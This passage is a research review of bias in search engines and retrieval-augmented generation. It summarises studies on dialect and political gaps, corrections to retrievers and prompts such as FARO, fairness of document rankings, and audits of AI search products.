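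The dialect study shows another limit of the matching method. The method compares people who typed identical queries and saw identical pages, so it can't detect a disadvantage that comes from how a group words its queries. A search engine could regularly give AAL speakers poor results and still pass this test. The Bing study also excluded users whose stated age or gender did not match what a program predicted from their searches. This removed false entries, but probably also people whose searches were unusual for their group.

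### Remedies for askers and readers

Tang and colleagues tested only one remedy, translating queries into the majority variety. It is easy to add to an existing system and helped the retrievers most sensitive to wording, but it made no difference to the others. An operator would have to test it on its own retriever first, and check that translations of medical questions don't drop or add symptoms.

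A system could reword political questions neutrally before searching. In Tang and colleagues' study, a language model wrote a neutral version of each matched question, but the paper does not use these versions, so nobody knows whether they would reduce the gap. Rewording could also remove what the asker wanted to know. Another option, removing political information from the embeddings, has the same risk. In the earlier work on gender, the strongest correction of this kind made the results clearly less relevant.

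A system can also leave the ranking unchanged and show the bias of the results on the page, as Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest. Their longer paper cites experiments by Epstein and Robertson in which manipulated rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and a later study in which alerts about the bias significantly reduced this effect. Those rankings were deliberately skewed, so alerts may help less with leanings as slight as those Tang and colleagues measured. Alerts also work only if people see the list of results, which they may not if a language model reads the articles and writes the answer.

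## Retrieval for language models that write the answer

Many AI assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever selects a few documents for the question, a program copies them into a language model's prompt, and the model writes the answer. The reader gets one text, sometimes with citations, instead of a list of results.

A language model can therefore turn a skewed selection of documents into a one-sided answer. If a results page lists seven articles against a higher minimum wage and three in favour, readers can see that both views exist. A language model that reads the same ten articles may write that a higher wage would reduce employment and omit the opposing view. Tang and colleagues point out that the answer can be affected in the same way when a retriever's results vary with the asker's politics or dialect.

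Low-ranked documents also lose more attention when a language model writes the answer than they do on a results page. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) assumes that the model gives equal attention to the first few documents and none to the rest. If the prompt holds only five documents, the sixth has no effect on the answer, whereas a person may scroll down to the sixth result on a page.

### Corpus, retriever and language model

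*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score to measure bias in each part of a RAG system: the share of documents or answers on one side minus the share on the other. For gender, the score runs from −1 (all concern men) to 1 (all concern women). For politics, it runs from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). The target is 0, which means equal shares.

They scored the retriever on the document it ranked first, the language model on its answers without a document, and the whole system on its answers with that document. The gender test has 145 questions, one of which asks for a famous athlete who broke multiple records. The political test has 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative statement to choose from. Either choice is acceptable, so a biased system makes no factual errors that would alert its users.

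The retriever scored −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. The table gives the scores of the language models alone and with retrieval.

| Language model | Gender, alone | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, alone | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
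| Gemma 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

A complete system's bias is not the sum of its retriever's and its language model's biases. For politics, every complete system scored between its two parts, but the system with Llama 8B scored close to the retriever, while the one with Gemma 27B scored close to the language model alone. For gender, three of the six systems leaned further towards men than either part did alone. The excess is small, since the change of 0.10 for Llama 8B amounts to about seven answers out of 145. It may arise because some top documents concern neither gender, which brings the retriever's score closer to zero but leaves the choice of a name to the language model.

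Kim and colleagues describe the relation as

$$R=s\,E+L+\epsilon$$

where $R$ is the bias of the system, $E$ that of the retriever and $L$ that of the language model alone. The sensitivity $s$ is 1 if the model's answers fully reflect a change in the retriever and 0 if they ignore it. The last term covers everything else, such as the quality of the document.

The last term, $\epsilon$, can be large. Without it, a liberal retriever would make a liberal model more liberal. Llama 8B instead became less liberal, moving from −0.85 to −0.50, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.35. Reading any document seems to change how the model answers, so its bias without documents is a poor guide to its bias with them. The corpus has no term of its own because its bias is already part of $E$.

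### Correcting the embedding model

Kim and colleagues then tried to correct the whole system through the retriever, a small embedding model with 109 million parameters. For gender, they trained it to place questions closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. For politics, they trained it to place questions closer to documents with conservative views and further from those with liberal views. To preserve the quality of its results, they either trained only its last few layers or blended the trained model with the original. They selected 20 of the resulting retrievers for each topic and connected each one to all six language models.

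For a given language model, the bias of the answers rose in a nearly straight line with the bias of the retriever. The retriever that produced balanced answers was usually biased in the opposite direction to the language model, so a balanced retriever can leave the answers biased. For Llama 405B to give gender-balanced answers, the retriever's gender score had to be 0.32, meaning the share of top documents about women was 32 percentage points higher than the share about men. For politics, the required score was 0.04 for Llama 405B, 0.40 for Llama 8B and 0.53 for Mistral.

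The researchers call the loss of relevance minimal. This is accurate for gender, where nDCG for the top result on a standard benchmark ranged from 0.519 to 0.528, compared with 0.526 for the original retriever. For politics, nDCG fell as low as 0.481, a loss of 9%.

The correction still worked after small changes in the mix of the corpus, but an operator who switches to another language model may need a different retriever. It also fails with models whose answers depend little on the retrieved documents. If a product lists its sources next to the answer, balancing the answers may require showing an unbalanced list.

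### FARO and prompts with several documents

Most RAG systems give the language model several documents, and their order may matter. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the linear model to prompts with two, three and five documents. Its algorithm, FARO, leaves the retriever unchanged and selects which retrieved documents the language model receives and in what order.

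Their political test has 200 neutral questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, and a corpus with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. The gender test has 220 questions, made by combining four templates with 55 occupations. One question is a request for a philosopher whose work had impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the possible answers. The corpus for this test consists of introductions to Wikipedia biographies of historical figures, about 25% of whom are women. The researchers used the same score as Kim and colleagues and counted a refusal to answer as 0.

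The uncorrected retriever amplified the gender imbalance of this corpus, and only 10% of its top results were about women. The answers reflected this, with Llama's gender score going from −0.07 without documents to −0.80 with one. For politics, where the retriever was nearly balanced, documents reduced the bias of the most liberal models. Qwen's score went from −0.80 without documents to −0.32 with one.

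Refusals make some scores misleading. Mistral scored a perfect 0 for gender without documents because it refused every question. Gemma refused 89% of the political questions without documents, but only 15.5% with one document. Its overall political score worsened slightly, from −0.10 to −0.165, while the score among the answers it gave improved from about −0.91 to −0.20. The prompt also includes the instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT", so the models may follow the documents more closely than an assistant normally would.

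To measure the influence of each position, the researchers split the corpus into its two groups. At position $p$, a program drew a document from the female or conservative group with probability $m_p$, and otherwise from the male or liberal group. The expected bias at that position is

$$E_p=2m_p-1$$

They tried 36 mixes for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five, and had the model answer all the questions with each mix. A regression then estimated the weights in

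$$R=\sum_{p} w_p\,E_p+b$$

where $w_p$ is the influence of position $p$ and $b$ is the bias that remains when every position is balanced. Suppose a model has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for two documents, and $b$ is −0.2 for politics. With balanced documents, its answers would still lean liberal by 0.2. If 70% of the documents in first place were conservative, $E_1$ would be 0.4, which adds 0.2 and cancels the bias.

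The real weights varied between models and topics. For politics, Llama and Gemma relied mostly on early documents, while Qwen relied on the documents more evenly. For gender, Qwen relied more on later documents. With five documents, some gender weights were negative, so placing a document about a woman in one of those positions made the model slightly more likely to choose a man.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on two topics with three prompt lengths, and report that the linear model predicted the bias of unseen mixes in 17 of the 24 settings. For politics, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation in every setting. It did worst on the gender test for Gemma with five documents, explaining only 40% of the variation, possibly because Gemma often refused to answer.

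FARO uses these weights to trade relevance against predicted bias:

1. For each question, it takes the 20 most relevant documents. Each has a relevance score $Rel$ and a label $a$, which is 1 for the female or conservative group and −1 for the other.
2. It picks a number $\mu$ and gives each document, at each position, the value $Rel-\frac{\mu}{N}w_p a$, where $N$ is the number of questions.
3. It finds the assignment of documents to positions with the highest total value, separately for each question. A standard method solves this step exactly.
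4. It repeats this for 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

With 200 questions, a weight of 0.5 and $\mu=-20$, a conservative document gains 0.05 and a liberal one loses 0.05. A conservative document with relevance 0.80 would then score higher than a liberal one with 0.89. Total relevance does not depend on the order of the documents, so FARO can also move documents to more influential positions without reducing it.

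The table gives the measured bias before and after the correction.

| Topic | Model | 2 documents | 3 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Llama | −0.260 to −0.040 | −0.240 to −0.060 | −0.250 to 0.040 |
| Politics | Gemma | −0.145 to −0.155 | −0.175 to −0.140 | −0.135 to −0.130 |
| Politics | Mistral | −0.350 to 0.050 | −0.360 to 0.040 | −0.365 to 0.080 |
| Politics | Qwen | −0.380 to 0.140 | −0.470 to 0.050 | −0.420 to −0.040 |
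| Gender | Llama | −0.800 to 0.018 | −0.755 to −0.082 | −0.664 to −0.132 |
| Gender | Gemma | −0.486 to −0.086 | −0.468 to −0.095 | −0.418 to −0.250 |
| Gender | Mistral | −0.764 to 0.077 | −0.623 to −0.041 | −0.495 to −0.155 |
| Gender | Qwen | −0.755 to −0.018 | −0.645 to −0.082 | −0.482 to −0.091 |

FARO reduced the average size of the bias from 0.30 to 0.08 for politics and from 0.61 to 0.09 for gender. The bias ended within the 0.1 limit in 17 of the 24 settings. The other seven were all three political settings with Gemma, the five-document gender settings for every model except Qwen, and the two-document political setting with Qwen, where FARO pushed the answers too far towards the conservative side.

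Gemma's political answers hardly changed because the linear model predicted that they were already within the limit, so FARO kept the most relevant documents. The researchers mention a weaker linear fit as a reason, but elsewhere they list Gemma among the models with the best fit for politics. A simpler explanation is that FARO picks the most relevant ranking within the limit, and the predicted bias of that ranking is often close to the limit. The average prediction error for politics was 0.03 to 0.08, enough to push the real bias over the limit.

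The corrected selections lost a moderate amount of relevance, scoring between 0.81 and 1 on a scale where 1 is the most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 the least. The score measures how similar the documents are to the question, not how good the answers are.

The comparison method, linear programming, gave similar relevance but found no solution for Qwen's political answers with three and five documents. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage of FARO, but the difference probably comes from how they implemented the two methods, because any ranking within the limit is also a valid solution of the linear program.

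FARO balances a whole set of questions rather than each answer, so opposite stereotypes can still cancel out, as in other signed averages. The published results give refusal rates only for the uncorrected systems. Gemma refused about half of the gender questions in most settings, so its low scores after the correction may partly reflect refusals. FARO also needs a group label for every document and a new set of weights for every language model. Estimating those weights for five documents and 200 questions takes 48,600 answers.

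### Does retrieval make answers less fair?

*Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with and without retrieval. It uses the TREC data on Wikipedia articles to build multiple-choice questions in which the model chooses which of two articles is relevant to a topic. One article is about a woman and the other about a man, or one is about a non-European subject and the other about a European one. The model can also choose both, neither or "insufficient information".

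In the table, a positive gap means the model picked the woman's or the non-European article more often than the other. "With documents" is the simplest form of RAG, which passes the retrieved documents to the model unchanged.

| Test | Correct answers, without and with documents | Gap, without and with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, both articles relevant | 88%, 90% | −0.015, −0.022 |
| Gender, neither relevant | 52%, 22% | 0.065, 0.169 |
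| Location, both relevant | 88%, 89% | 0.119, −0.029 |
| Location, neither relevant | 55%, 24% | 0.008, −0.048 |

Retrieval widened three of the four gaps and greatly narrowed the fourth. The largest increase, for gender when neither article was relevant, favoured women, who are the minority in Wikipedia biographies. Accuracy also collapsed in that case, apparently because the retrieved documents led the model to judge irrelevant articles relevant. The results therefore don't support a general claim that RAG favours majority groups. Each test has 4,800 questions, but they cover only 48 topics, so gaps of one or two points may not hold for other topics.

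The order of the documents clearly affected the gap. When both articles were relevant and the model received exactly the two correct documents, the gap was −0.133 with the man's document first and −0.009 with the woman's first. These average about −0.07, so the model slightly favoured men even after allowing for order. Wu and colleagues suggest putting the disadvantaged group's documents first, which agrees with the finding behind FARO that position matters.

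*No Free Lunch* (2024) reports that RAG can make answers less fair even when the documents are clean. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that retrieval often worsens unfairness in small language models (up to about 8 billion parameters).

### Exposure, usefulness and attribution by group

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, asked whether retrieval helps with some subjects more than others. They defined groups by the topic's period and popularity, and by the article's age and the first letter of its title. None of these is demographic, but the same measures would work for gender or ethnicity.

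They used Wikipedia articles on cities, geography and military history. In one task, the model wrote an article from its title, and in the other it wrote a title for an article. The researchers scored each text by its overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each group, they also measured three things:

- **Exposure:** the group's share of the ten documents that the model receives.
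- **Utility:** how much a document improves the text when the model receives only that document. A document that makes the text worse counts as 0.
- **Attribution:** whether the content of a document supports the generated text, as judged by another language model. This estimates which documents the model used.

Retrieval raised average scores but often widened the differences between groups. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with BM25. Dehghan and McDonald conclude that RAG mostly widens these gaps. Their conclusion holds for writing articles, but for titles in geography and military history, retrieval narrowed the gap more often than it widened it.

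Exposure, utility and attribution correlated positively with a group's score in some settings and negatively in others. The researchers suggest that a negative correlation can arise because groups with low scores have more room to improve. Chance is another explanation, since each correlation covers only four groups. Four random values fall in perfect order, rising or falling, about once in 12 tries. The study is therefore better evidence that gaps exist than of what causes them.

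### Giving equally useful documents equal chances

A fixed ranking always puts the same few documents in the prompt, even if others are just as useful. Kim and Diaz instead draw a new ranking for each request, so that useful documents take turns, as in the TREC task with repeated rankings. At each position, the probability of drawing document $d$ from those that remain is proportional to $\exp(s_d^{\alpha})$, where $s_d$ is its retrieval score on a scale from 1 to 2. The highest-scoring document is only 2.7 times as likely to come first as the lowest-scoring one when $\alpha=1$, but over 3 million times as likely when $\alpha=4$, so at $\alpha=4$ the order of documents with clearly different scores hardly varies.

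They tested 12 combinations of retrievers and language models on seven tasks, and published detailed results for two of the tasks. Output quality with slightly randomised rankings was at least as good as with fixed ones in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, so the evidence shows little loss rather than a reliable gain. With almost completely random rankings, quality fell significantly in 21 of the 24 comparisons.

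Fairer retrieval usually led the language model to use its sources more evenly, but the model also used a smaller share of the documents it received. The method treats each document individually and ignores groups, so it keeps whatever mix of groups the useful documents have. Each reader still gets an answer based on a single draw.

### Audits of AI search products

Most of these experiments used open models, which are far weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026. There is little evidence on demographic bias in deployed AI search products. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports that there are few audits of generative search engines. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked four such engines for AI-generated sources but left the bias of the sources to future work.

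In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) came closest to isolating the effect of retrieval in a commercial model. In August 2026, they asked the model to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, with web search on and off. Without search, 11% of the recommended doctors matched a real clinician in the city; with search, 64% did. Search also removed most of the disadvantage for smaller cities, and the model recommended financial firms with cleaner records when it was on. The researchers did not analyse the providers' gender or race.

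Ibrahim and Zaki summarise two earlier audits. Haupt and colleagues asked chatbots 40,500 times for orthopaedic surgeons in four cities, and the real surgeons among the answers were disproportionately male and white. Parikh and colleagues found a gender skew for plastic surgeons who operate around the eyes. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, no earlier audit of this kind compared answers with and without search, so the cause could be the language model, the retrieved pages or the profession itself.

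Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the forum. They submitted each of 10,000 questions three times and compared the comments it quoted with those it left out. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. Formal advice was more likely to appear than personal experience, and the summaries used "I" much less than the original comments. Goyal and colleagues did not identify the commenters' age, gender or politics, but they cite research in which ranking by popularity over-represents majority views.

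They also found that answers to the same question changed between runs, mainly because the system retrieved different posts. An audit of demographic bias would therefore have to repeat each question. It could extend Ibrahim and Zaki's design by recording the gender and age of each doctor recommended with search on and off, and comparing them with those of all doctors of the same specialty in the city.
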